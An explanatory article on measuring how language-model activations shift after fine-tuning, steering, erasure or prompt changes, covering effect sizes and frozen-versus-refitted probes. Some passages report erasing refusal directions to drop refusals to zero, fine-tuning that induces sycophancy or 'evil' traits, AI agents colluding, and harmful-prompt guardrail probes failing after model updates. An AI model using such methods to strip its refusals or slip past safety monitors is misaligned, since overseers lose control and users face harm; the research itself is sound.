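# Measuring How a Model's Internal Representations Change After an Intervention

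## What is compared before and after an intervention

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate results. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, each result is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, with one list for every word or word fragment at every stage of the computation. Researchers call these lists activations and treat them as the model's internal representation of the text. The activations change when someone intervenes by retraining the model, altering its activations while it runs, or giving it a different prompt. Measuring that change can show what the intervention did inside the network, which is often unclear from the model's answers alone.

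Researchers measure these changes for different purposes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether a detector for harmful requests, built on one model's activations, still works on models that developers later train from it. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, studied how to isolate what safety training changes. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used the change to work out what a model had learned in its latest training, without looking at the training data. In each case, the result depends on which activations the researchers choose to compare.

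### Activations and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron processes each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector at each position. The vector is therefore a running total of the token's original vector and the output of every layer so far, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream.

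An activation is the model's internal vector for one input, at one layer and one token position. Its length is the model's width, which is 2,304 numbers in the small model Gemma 2 2B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Because each layer only adds to the activations, a vector inserted at layer 10 is still part of the sum at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) gives this as the reason adding vectors to activations can control a model. The change at layer 20 therefore contains the original vector plus any changes it caused in the outputs of the layers in between.

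Elhage and colleagues also conclude that rotating the whole space of activations, along with the weight matrices that interact with it, would not change the model's behavior. So there is no reason to expect a single coordinate, such as number 1,507, to mean anything by itself, and researchers look for directions instead.

### Directions, and how a probe reads them

The linear representation hypothesis holds that many properties a person could name, such as sentiment or harmfulness, correspond to directions in activation space. One version, which *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) sets out, writes an activation as

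h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

where b is a constant, the v's are nearly perpendicular vectors of length one, and each α is the strength of one property in this input. If that is roughly right, measuring a property means estimating its α, and changing it means adding some multiple of its v.

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one mean activation from another. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran a model on simple statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", some true and some false. The mean activation over the true statements minus the mean over the false ones gives a difference-of-means direction, Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, which can be rescaled to unit length. The dot product of a new activation with this direction is a score for truth.

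A linear probe works the same way, except that its direction can be learned through training. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation h, computes w·h + b, and outputs yes if the result is above a threshold. This score depends only on the part of the activation that lies along w, so, as Tsatsos points out, an activation can move any distance perpendicular to w without changing the score.

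The direction that best separates two classes usually differs from the difference of their means, Δμ. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and the class means differ by 2 on the first and 1 on the second. Within each class, the coordinates are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Then Δμ is (2, 1), and dividing each entry by that coordinate's variance gives the best separating direction, (0.5, 4), which is about 56° away. The class means are 1.24 within-class standard deviations apart along Δμ and 2.24 apart along the best direction. With thousands of coordinates, the best direction is found by multiplying Δμ by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix.

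Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two in three models. For truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that changed the model's behaviour most lay closer to the difference of means than did the direction that detected the property best. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The phrase "the truth direction" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says how they computed it.

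### Three kinds of intervention

Some interventions change the weights, the fixed numbers that training produces. Fine-tuning continues the training on new data. In distillation, the new data are texts generated by a stronger model. DeepSeek made the distilled models in Tsatsos's study from 800,000 such samples. Fine-tuning can also implant false facts, as Minder and colleagues did by training models on synthetic documents, including a set about baking cakes. Weight changes vary greatly in size. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos compared activations for the same prompt by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Distillation gave average cosines of 0.79 to 0.96. For a set of models that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, the figure was 0.9998 or higher, so there was hardly any change to study.

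Other interventions change activations during a run but not the weights. Steering adds a direction to the activation. Sadeghi and Becker replace the activation h with h + a‖h‖w, so the added vector's length is a fixed fraction a of the activation's length. When they steered models toward "unknown" on trivia questions, the rate of "I don't know" answers rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answers varied between attempts, and by 2 to 5 points where the model repeated the same wrong answer. Erasing subtracts the part of the activation that lies along a unit direction v, leaving h − (v·h)v. Nakamura erased three directions across a band of layers in Gemma-2-9B-it, and the share of harmful requests the model refused fell from 99% to zero. Erasing three random directions left it at 99%. The formula determines the change at the layer where someone steers or erases,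 so measuring it there checks little more than the code, and measurements at later layers are more informative.

The third kind changes only the prompt. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) used three methods to adapt Gemma 2 2B to labelling toxic comments without changing its weights. An automatic search rewrote the written instruction, which ended up about 1,850 tokens long. Prompt tuning inserted learned vectors at the input as if they were extra tokens. Prefix tuning supplied learned vectors to the attention part of every layer.

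### The paired design

The basic measurement is the same for all of these. Take n inputs and run each through the model before the intervention, recording the activation at one layer and one token position. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix with n rows and d columns, where d is the width. Then do the same after the intervention with the same inputs, tokens, layer and position. Row i of both matrices now belongs to the same text, and the displacement of input i is

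δᵢ = h′ᵢ − hᵢ

where h′ᵢ is the activation afterwards.

Pairing removes the differences between texts, which are often much larger than the effect of the intervention. Suppose three inputs score 2, 5 and 11 along some direction before the intervention, and 3, 6 and 12 after it. The displacement is exactly 1 for every input. But the group averages are 6 and 7, and the standard deviation within each group is about 4.6, so comparing two unpaired samples with these statistics would give almost no evidence of a change.

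Averaging the displacements keeps only what all inputs share. If half the inputs move by +3 and half by −3, the mean is zero even though every input moved. Aleksandrov and colleagues therefore report the squared length of the mean displacement as a share of the average squared length of the individual displacements. For the rewritten instruction, this share was 0.96 at layer 6, where nearly every input moved the same way. It fell to 0.64 at layer 18, where the movement depended more on the comment.

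The shared part can carry a lot of information. Minder and colleagues averaged displacements over 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, separately for each of the first five token positions. When they added the average to the fine-tuned model as a steering vector, the model generated text resembling its fine-tuning data.

Subtracting representations also requires a common coordinate system. A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's, but two models trained separately need not share one and may differ in width. Sadeghi and Becker use neutral text to fit a linear map between the two spaces. If the models have different vocabularies, their tokens must also be matched, since "1989" may be one token in one model and "198" plus "9" in the other. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) widens a window of tokens in each model until both windows contain the same text, then pairs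 their final tokens.

### Where the pairing breaks

Chat models take their input in a chat template, a fixed layout whose special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The base model, which has not had chat training, has no such template. If each model is run in its usual format, the difference between their representations mixes the effect of training with the effect of the extra tokens.

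Nakamura measured this effect by counting the perpendicular directions needed to hold 95% of the total squared displacement. For Llama-3.1-8B, the count averaged about 46 across layers when the templates didn't match and 12 when both models used the same template. The mismatch inflated the count 3.9-fold for Llama, 2.0-fold for Gemma-2-9B and 2.2-fold for Qwen-2.5-7B.

If the base and chat models both get chat-formatted prompts, the base model's activations may be a poor baseline. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) found that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produces gibberish on such prompts. Tsatsos instead gave every model raw text, which put the chat models outside their normal format. Both approaches keep the input format the same across models. If they lead to different answers, the effect of the training depends on the format, and it would be a mistake to report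 only one.

A longer prompt causes a similar problem. Adding 1,850 tokens of instruction before a comment moves every token of the comment to a later position and gives attention new text to draw on. Some of this is the intended effect, but when Aleksandrov and colleagues used filler of the same length as a placebo, the activations also moved, and the model performed worse on the task. *StateSwap* (2026) limits the problem by giving competing instructions the same number of tokens, so that the token it reads is always at the same position.

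### Which token, or which average

In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. *Monkey Jump* (2026) trained linear classifiers to predict task labels from activations at different token positions. At one layer, accuracy was 82–90% at the final token and 47–57% at the thirtieth token from the end.

The last token is not always the right one to compare, though. Marks and Tegmark looked for a representation of truth at the punctuation that closes a statement. When they used the last word instead, the main pattern sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

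The token position at which a representation is read can determine which property is measured. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found harmfulness represented at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the tokens after it. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, the directions for harmfulness and refusal are nearly perpendicular (cosine 0.16), according to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026). Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning which reversed a model's refusals barely affected its representation of harmfulness. Someone who measured only at the instruction's last token could wrongly conclude that such training changes very little.

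Averaging over tokens avoids having to choose one position, but it dilutes local changes. If the value at one token in twenty changes by 4 and the others stay the same, the average changes by 0.2. Averaging a linear probe's scores, as one design in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) does, gives the same result as scoring the average activation, so it dilutes changes equally. Averaging may also make the measurement steadier. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes on the average of a response did about as well as probes on its last token when the test data resembled the training data, and better when it did not. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) instead reads fine-tuning traces from the first five tokens, where they are strongest.

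### What a single number blurs

Even in a sound design, a cosine of 0.9 between the activations before and after an intervention shows only that they moved. It doesn't show whether the information of interest survived, or whether it now lies along a different direction. In Tsatsos's distilled models, the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts turned by 30° to 35°, yet the old probe worked about as well as before. Its AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores above a random safe one, changed by between −0.011 and +0.010. Aleksandrov and colleagues, by contrast, found that after they changed the prompt, the information was still there but the old probe no longer detected it reliably. That probe had scored 0.77 to 0.83 on the original activations and fell to between 0.16 and 0.73 on the new ones, while a freshly trained probe reached 0.74 to 0.80.

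Sadeghi and Becker also measure how much steering changes the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences, because displacement along the intended direction doesn't show whether anything else changed. They compare directions only when this side effect is equal.

Erasing parts of the displacement can test whether the model uses it. Nakamura split the displacement in Llama into perpendicular components and erased them one at a time. Erasing the largest cut refusals from 97% to 84%, while erasing the second largest left them at 99%.

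## Movement along a chosen direction, and its effect size

To see whether an intervention moved an input toward a property such as refusal, researchers project the input's displacement onto the property's unit direction v by taking the dot product:

sᵢ = v · δᵢ = v · h′ᵢ − v · hᵢ

The projection sᵢ is the change in input i's score along v, and it is positive when the input moved toward the property. The average of sᵢ over all inputs is the projection shift. It equals the projection of the average displacement onto v.

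### Splitting the movement in two

Every displacement is the sum of a part along v, which is (v · δ)v, and a part at right angles to it, δ⊥ = δ − (v · δ)v. By Pythagoras' theorem, their squared lengths add up to the whole:

‖δ‖² = (v · δ)² + ‖δ⊥‖²

Dividing (v · δ)² by ‖δ‖² gives the share of the displacement δ's squared length that lies along v. If δ is (3, 4, 12) and v points along the first coordinate, the projection is 3, the length of δ is 13, and the share is 9/169, or about 5%. A score along v doesn't measure the other 95%. The share has no sign, so it should appear next to the projection, which shows whether the input moved toward the property or away from it.

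A share of 5% can still be large, because a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space captures on average only 1/4,096 of the squared length, or 0.024%. But this baseline is easy to exceed, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a direction estimated from activations is likely to be one of the more variable ones.

For a set of inputs, the share depends on whether we average the displacements before or after squaring them. Suppose one input moves by (1, 5) and another by (1, −5). Their mean displacement, which keeps only the movement they have in common, is (1, 0), so 100% of it lies along the first coordinate. If we instead add up the squared lengths input by input, which counts all of their movement, that coordinate accounts for only 2 out of 52, or 4%.

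### Why raw units mislead

A projection shift of 1.0 is hard to interpret without a scale, because activations get longer as they pass through the network. The Alignment Forum post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* found that they grow by about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL, which compounds to almost a sixfold increase over 40 layers. The post's preferred explanation is that a layer can't easily cancel earlier layers' output, but can easily overshadow it with slightly larger output. *Angular Steering* (2025) found exponential growth in every model it tested, at rates that differed even within one model family. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that activations are also longer in larger models. A shift of 1.0 could therefore be substantial at an early layer of a small model and negligible at a late layer of a large one.

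One remedy is to divide by the length of the activations. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) expresses the strength of steering as η = αm/r, where α is the steering coefficient, m is the length of the steering vector, and r is the typical length of unsteered activations at that layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead uses each activation's own length. The two methods nearly agree if activations at a layer are about equally long. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found this roughly true in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, but not in most layers of Gemma. It also found that probes trained on activations rescaled to length one did about as well as probes trained on the originals, while probes given only the length performed near chance. So dividing by length discards little information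 about the concepts in those tests.

Activation length is still an arbitrary unit for measuring change in any particular property. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered a vision-language model along emotion directions at layers 22 to 24, where activations had average lengths of about 244 to 391. The differences between class means had lengths of only 33 to 59, so moving an activation by its own length would have moved it about seven times as far as the class means were apart. A better unit is how much inputs normally differ along v.

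### Effect sizes for paired activations

An effect size divides the shift by a standard deviation. For Cohen's d, the divisor is the pooled standard deviation of the scores before and after:

d = (M′ − M) / σ_pooled, where σ_pooled = √((σ² + σ′²)/2)

M and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores before the intervention, and M′ and σ′ are the mean and standard deviation after it. This form of σ_pooled assumes the same number of inputs before and after, which a paired design guarantees.

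The intervention may change the spread as well as the mean. Suppose the mean score rises by 1 while the standard deviation falls from 4 to 2. The pooled standard deviation is 3.16, so d is 0.32, but part of that effect size comes from the narrower spread. Glass's Δ avoids this by dividing by the standard deviation before the intervention, which gives 0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation after the intervention would give 0.5. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) recommends stating which version was used, because researchers call several calculations "Cohen's d".

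Both d and Δ ignore the pairing. The paired version, d_z, divides the mean shift by the standard deviation of the individual shifts sᵢ. If ρ is the correlation between an input's scores before and after, that standard deviation is √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′). When the spread stays the same, it simplifies to σ√(2(1 − ρ)), so

d_z = d / √(2(1 − ρ))

Suppose the mean projection rises from 2.0 to 3.0, the standard deviation is 4.0 both before and after, and the correlation between the before and after projections is 0.9. Then d is 1.0/4.0 = 0.25. The individual shifts have a standard deviation of 4.0 × √0.2 = 1.79, so d_z is 1.0/1.79 = 0.56. With the same mean shift of 1.0, d_z would equal d if the correlation were 0.5 and would be 1.77 if it were 0.99.

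If the scores are normally distributed, a d of 0.25 means that a random activation from after the intervention scores higher than a random one from before it 57% of the time. A d_z of 0.56 means that 71% of inputs had higher scores after the intervention. With 100 inputs, a paired t-test would give t = 5.6, while an unpaired test on the same data would give t = 1.8, below the usual significance threshold of about 2.

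Statisticians disagree about whether d_z measures the size of an effect. Lakens cites the objection that a high correlation between the paired measurements makes an effect easier to notice but no larger, so d_z overstates it. He generally recommends versions closer to d for comparing studies, but considers d_z defensible when the research question is about change within individuals. In activation studies the correlation is often high, because the same text goes through nearly the same network, so a tiny but uniform shift can produce a very large d_z. Reporting d as well shows when the shift is small. Both are estimates from a sample and need confidence intervals.

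Cohen's labels for small, medium and large effects (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8) are little help here. Lakens calls them arbitrary even in psychology, where they originated. For activations, it is more meaningful to compare the shift with the distance between two classes along the same direction. If harmful and harmless prompts are 8 units apart, a shift of 1 unit covers an eighth of that distance.

### Separation between two classes

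That distance has an effect size of its own, called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean scores of the two classes and σ is their common standard deviation. The usual model behind it, which *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* sets out, consists of two normal distributions with equal variance. The arithmetic is the same as for Cohen's d, but d compares the same inputs at two times, while d′ compares two kinds of input at one time.

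Under that model, d′ also determines the AUC. Take one random score from each class and subtract. The difference has a mean of μ₁ − μ₀ and a standard deviation of σ√2, because the variances of independent scores add. The chance that it is positive is therefore

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A d′ of 1 gives an AUC of 0.76, 2 gives 0.92, 3 gives 0.98 and 4 gives 0.998. AUC thus becomes insensitive once the classes are well apart. An intervention that cuts d′ from 4 to 3 removes a quarter of the separation but lowers AUC by less than 0.02.

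In *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, Austin and Steyerberg (2012) derived this formula and tested it in simulations. It predicted the actual AUC very accurately up to about 0.8 to 0.9 when the variable was normally distributed overall. It was least accurate with strongly skewed (log-normal) data. In records of 9,298 heart attack patients, age predicted death within 30 days with an AUC of 0.759. The formula gave 0.760 when they allowed each group its own variance, and 0.790 when they assumed equal variances. It's safer to compute AUC directly from the scores and use the formula only to convert published figures.

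An intervention can shift scores along a direction without changing how well they separate two classes. Suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average and harmful prompts score 8, with a standard deviation of 4 in each class, so d′ is 2. If fine-tuning raises every score by 1, d within each class is 0.25, but d′ and AUC stay the same. If it raises only the harmful prompts' scores by 1, d′ increases to 2.25 and AUC to 0.94. The mean over all prompts should therefore not be used alone, because it rises by 1 whether every prompt shifts by 1 or half of them shift by 2.

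| Measure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Projection shift | M′ − M | How far did the scores move, in this layer's units? |
| Cohen's d | shift ÷ pooled standard deviation | How large is the shift next to the differences between inputs? |
| Glass's Δ | shift ÷ standard deviation before | How large is it next to the original differences between inputs? |
| d_z | shift ÷ standard deviation of individual shifts | How consistently did inputs move? |
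| d′ | class gap ÷ common standard deviation | How far apart are two classes? |
| AUC | Φ(d′/√2) for equal normal classes | How often does a positive example outscore a negative one? |

Standardized measures have no units, so researchers can use them to compare layers. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) computed the separation between high-collusion and low-collusion activations at all 28 layers of a model. The separation was strongest at roughly layers 12 to 22, and the researchers chose layer 18 for steering after also checking how well steering worked.

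A direction's effect size should be measured on different inputs from those used to find the direction. If two classes of 100 activations each are pure random noise, with equal variance in all 4,096 coordinates, the difference-of-means direction will separate them by about √(2 × 4,096/100) = 9 standard deviations, because it was fitted to chance differences between them. On new inputs, the expected separation is zero. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the inflation is smaller, but removing it still requires new inputs.

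### Why steering guarantees a shift

With steering, anyone can work out the projection shift in advance. Adding αv to an activation gives

v · (h + αv) = v · h + α

because v · v = 1. At that layer, every input's score rises by exactly α, whether or not v has anything to do with the property. All of the movement lies along v. The individual shifts don't vary, so d_z is infinite, and d is α/σ, which a researcher can make as large as desired by increasing α. A random direction would produce the same perfect results when measured along itself.

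Adding αv to an activation raises its score along another direction w by α(w · v), so measuring along w instead of v doesn't necessarily give an independent check. If v and w are unit vectors with a cosine of 0.5, the addition alone raises the score along w by 0.5α. A probe trained on the same examples that produced v may therefore be a poor check on steering, because its direction may be similar to v.

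At later layers, the quantity to report is the shift minus α, because the residual stream still carries the added αv. If someone adds 10 units at layer 10 and measures a shift of 14 at layer 20, the layers in between contributed 4. A shift of 3 would mean they cancelled 7 of the 10 units added.

The effect of an intervention can also be measured further from where it is applied, in the model's output. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses logits, the model's raw scores for possible next tokens. It takes the logit of the answer that shows the target behaviour, subtracts the logit of the answer that lacks it, and plots the average difference against steering strength. The slope of the best-fitting line is the behaviour's steerability. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared steering results with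 d′ along the difference-of-means line for 36 datasets of two-choice questions, using Llama 2 7B Chat. Behaviours with better-separated classes were more reliably steerable. The intervention does not guarantee this result, though it does guarantee the shift at the steered layer.

A large enough push in any direction disturbs the model, so even a change in output may have little to do with the concept. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* therefore requires three results before attributing an effect to a concept's direction. Adding the direction for a target such as Paris must make the target more probable relative to a control concept, adding the control's direction must do the reverse, and adding random directions must not have the effect.

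### Persona vectors and the shift after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning avoids this circularity, because nobody adds v to the activations. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), which uses projection to track changes in a model's character. Its automated pipeline takes the name and description of a trait and writes prompts that elicit opposite behaviours. The persona vector is the difference between the model's activations in responses that show the trait and in responses that don't. The main experiments covered evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up information) in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

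The researchers then fine-tuned models on various datasets that induce these traits. One dataset consisted of maths problems with wrong answers, and a model trained on it showed all three traits. They calculated each shift by subtracting the original model's mean activation from the fine-tuned model's and projecting the difference onto the persona vector. The shifts correlated strongly with changes in the traits the models displayed, including unintended changes. The calculation doesn't guarantee this correlation, because the shifts come from activations and the trait measurements come from the text of the responses.

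Interventions support the link. When Anthropic subtracted the persona vector from a fine-tuned model's activations during generation, the trait weakened, although the model also became less capable. Before any training, Anthropic also measured how far a dataset's responses differed along the persona vector from the ones the model would have written itself. This "projection difference" predicted which datasets would induce which traits. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations, training on the samples with the highest projection differences increased the trait more than training on random samples did.

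When a dataset induces three bad traits at once, a correlation between one vector and its trait doesn't show that the vector is specific to that trait. If the traits rise together, the sycophancy vector could track evil almost as well as it tracks sycophancy. Showing specificity requires each vector to predict its own trait better than it predicts the other traits.

Fine-tuning can also move activations in ways that have little to do with the trait. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured mean displacements at layer 31 over 50 neutral prompts in 24 versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each fine-tuned toward a different trait. One shared axis accounted for 52% of each displacement's length, or about 27% of its squared length. If a trait's vector has a component along this axis, almost any fine-tuning will look like a shift in that trait.

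The same study also found that none of its 276 pairs of displacements pointed in opposite directions, even when the two traits were opposites in behaviour. A negative shift along a cruelty vector therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has become kind.

Projecting onto an old vector also assumes that the vector keeps its meaning, but training can rotate directions, as it did in Tsatsos's distilled models. There is some evidence that persona vectors keep their meaning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted them from early checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of a base model and found that they still steered the finished chat model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

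### Total movement, consistency and centroid distance

Other measures don't need a direction chosen in advance. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, tested whether steering continues to work when prompts change, and used two such measures to examine the activations. The first, which they call Align, is the average length of the displacements:

Align = mean of ‖δᵢ‖

Despite the name, and although they describe it in places as alignment with the steering vector, the formula doesn't contain v. A large value shows that steering moved the activations a long way, in any direction. The second measure, latent directional consistency (LDC), is the average cosine between each displacement and the mean displacement δ̄:

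LDC = mean of cos(δᵢ, δ̄)

LDC equals 1 if all inputs move in the same direction. It stays slightly above 0 for unrelated displacements, about 0.14 for 50 of equal length, because each displacement is part of the mean it is compared with. Adding the same vector to every input makes LDC 1 at that point by construction, so a lower value afterward shows that later computation responded differently to different inputs.

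Ding and colleagues applied both measures to Llama-2-13B-chat after steering it toward refusal with a direction from a trained classifier. They then encoded the questions in Base64, a format that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Align rose from 54.73 to 62.40 and LDC from 0.595 to 0.907, so the activations moved farther and more uniformly. Yet the average probability of the target answer fell from 0.75 to 0.49, about chance for these two-choice questions. Consistency may have risen because the encoded prompts, which all began with the same instructions, resembled each other more.

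They contrast this with Gemma-7B, which was steered along a difference-of-means direction and passed their robustness test. Its Align rose from 16.86 to 30.75 and its LDC from 0.748 to 0.949, and they conclude that these values match its good result on the test. But the test only requires a model to keep 80% of its original probability. Gemma's fell from 0.58 to 0.48, so it passed because its original probability was lower. In both models the internal measures improved while the steered behaviour dropped to chance, which is evidence against using these measures to predict whether steering will work.

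Centroid distance is the length of the mean displacement. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it to measure how far a model drifts during training. The method averages the activations for a set of prompts in each model, which gives two points called centroids, and takes the distance between them:

D = ‖μ′ − μ‖ = ‖δ̄‖

The projection shift along any direction is at most D. D also combines the two measures from *FaithSteer-BENCH*, and equals Align multiplied by LDC if all displacements are equally long. Movements that cancel across inputs therefore do not contribute to D. Since D is in raw units, it can be used to compare training methods on the same model and prompts, but not to compare different models.

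The paper fine-tuned three Llama and Qwen models on about 25,000 maths examples. Its own method penalizes changes to the directions that each weight matrix amplifies most. In plots of the activations, models trained this way were generally among the closest to the original. The plots show only two dimensions, so distances in them can be smaller than D but never larger.

A larger shift in the centroid sometimes came with less damage. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the centroid often moved farthest under dynamic fine-tuning, a method that weights each training token by the probability the model already gives it. The original model averaged 47.3 on six benchmarks unrelated to maths. Dynamic fine-tuning reduced this to 43.8, the paper's own method to 42.8 and ordinary fine-tuning to 41.1. But when each model had four attempts per question and any success counted, the paper's method scored highest,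 at 66.1, and dynamic fine-tuning lowest, at 61.3.

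## Probe performance before and after

Researchers compare two probes to find out whether activations still contain a piece of information after an intervention. They train one probe on activations recorded before the intervention and apply it unchanged afterwards; this is the frozen probe. They train another probe of the same kind, the refitted probe, on activations recorded after the intervention.

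The comparison uses three scores:

- the frozen probe on the old activations
- the frozen probe on the new activations
- the refitted probe on the new activations

All three scores should come from the same held-out inputs, and both probes should use the same training inputs. Differences between the scores then come from the activations, not from the choice of examples.

If the frozen probe still works, the information is where it was. If the frozen probe fails but the refitted one works, the information survived in a form the frozen probe can't use. If both fail, a probe of this kind can no longer find the information, though a more powerful one might.

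### A worked example

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and harmful and harmless prompts are equally common. Activations have a mean of (1, 0) on harmful prompts and (−1, 0) on harmless ones, and each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best probe uses the first coordinate as its score and labels a prompt harmful if the score is above 0. Each class mean is one standard deviation from that threshold, so accuracy is Φ(1) = 84%. The means are two standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of 0.92.

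An intervention rotates every activation by 30° and then adds (1.5, 0). The rotation moves the class means to (0.87, 0.50) for harmful prompts and (−0.87, −0.50) for harmless ones. The shift then moves them to (2.37, 0.50) and (0.63, −0.50). The spread within each class stays the same because it was equal in all directions.

The frozen probe still uses the first coordinate and a threshold of 0. It correctly classifies Φ(2.37) = 99% of harmful prompts, but now only Φ(−0.63) = 26% of harmless ones. Its accuracy is the average of these two rates, 63%. The gap between the mean scores is 1.73, down from 2, so AUC falls only to Φ(1.73/√2) = 0.89.

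A refitted probe uses the rotated direction, (0.87, 0.50), and has a threshold of 1.30, halfway between the class means. The means are two standard deviations apart along this direction, so accuracy returns to 84% and AUC to 0.92.

Keeping the old direction and moving only the threshold, to 1.5, raises accuracy to Φ(0.87) = 81%. The displaced threshold therefore accounts for about 18 of the 21 lost percentage points, and the rotation for the other 3.

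Other changes to the same two classes give different patterns:

| Change | Frozen accuracy | Frozen AUC | Refitted accuracy | Refitted AUC | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 0.92 | 84% | 0.92 | Nothing |
| Shift by (1.5, 0) | 65% | 0.92 | 84% | 0.92 | Only the threshold is displaced |
| Rotation by 30°, then the shift | 63% | 0.89 | 84% | 0.92 | Mostly a displaced threshold |
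| Rotation by 90° | 50% | 0.50 | 84% | 0.92 | The information moved to another direction |
| Class means move to (±0.25, 0) | 60% | 0.64 | 60% | 0.64 | Most of the information is lost |

Three of these rows have frozen accuracy between 60% and 65%, each for a different reason. Telling these reasons apart requires both AUC and a refitted probe.

### Why accuracy, AUC and calibration disagree

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a uniform shift doesn't affect it. Accuracy also depends on where the scores lie relative to the threshold.

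Calibration is stricter still, because it requires the right scale as well as the right threshold. Many probes output a probability, and a probe is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the inputs it rates at 0.8 are positive. In the worked example, the calibrated probability before the intervention is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), where x is the first coordinate. After the intervention, a prompt with x = 1.5 is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, but the frozen probe gives it a 95% chance of being harmful. Subtracting 1.5 from every score corrects this case, but the probabilities are still slightly too extreme because the rotation brought the classes closer together along x. A prompt with x = 2.5 would get 88%, when the true figure is 85%.

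Accuracy can also change because one class becomes more common. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model has watched enough of a video to answer a question. The training data had equal numbers of "ready" and "not ready" cases, but in seven of the twelve test sets only 13% to 29% of cases were "ready". On those seven, accuracy with the old threshold averaged 23 percentage points below the best threshold's accuracy. Refitting the threshold on eight labelled videos closed 93% of that gap. Even the best threshold beat a rule that always answers "not ready" by less than 3 points. Accuracy was a poor measure of what the probe had detected, so the paper relies on other statistics for its main results.

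### When the threshold is displaced

A displaced threshold matters most for detectors that should rarely raise a false alarm. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign ones. They then applied the probes, unchanged, to updated versions of the same models. The false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half in 11 of 18 comparisons, but AUC never changed by more than 0.0058.

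The largest increase came from moving a probe from the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version. The share of benign prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, and the share of harmful prompts flagged rose from 40% to 79%. Moving a probe from the first instruction-tuned release of Mistral-7B to the second made it flag too few prompts instead. The false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value, and the share of harmful prompts flagged halved, from 74% to 37%. AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

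Such large effects don't require a large shift. If benign scores are normally distributed, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If every score rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, so it flags 15%.

Changes in the spread of scores matter too. Shire and Kim rescaled the old benign scores to the mean and standard deviation of the new ones, and checked whether this reproduced the new false-positive rate. The rescaled scores gave a rate within a factor of 1.5 of the new one in 57 of 63 comparisons, but in only 17 of the 22 where the rate had changed.

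Eight of the 11 failures were in the first group of nine comparisons, which were mostly updates from a base model to an instruction-tuned one. The other three were in the second group of nine, which were mostly updates between instruction-tuned models. But the groups also differed in their data and prompt format, so this doesn't establish that the first kind of update is worse for thresholds.

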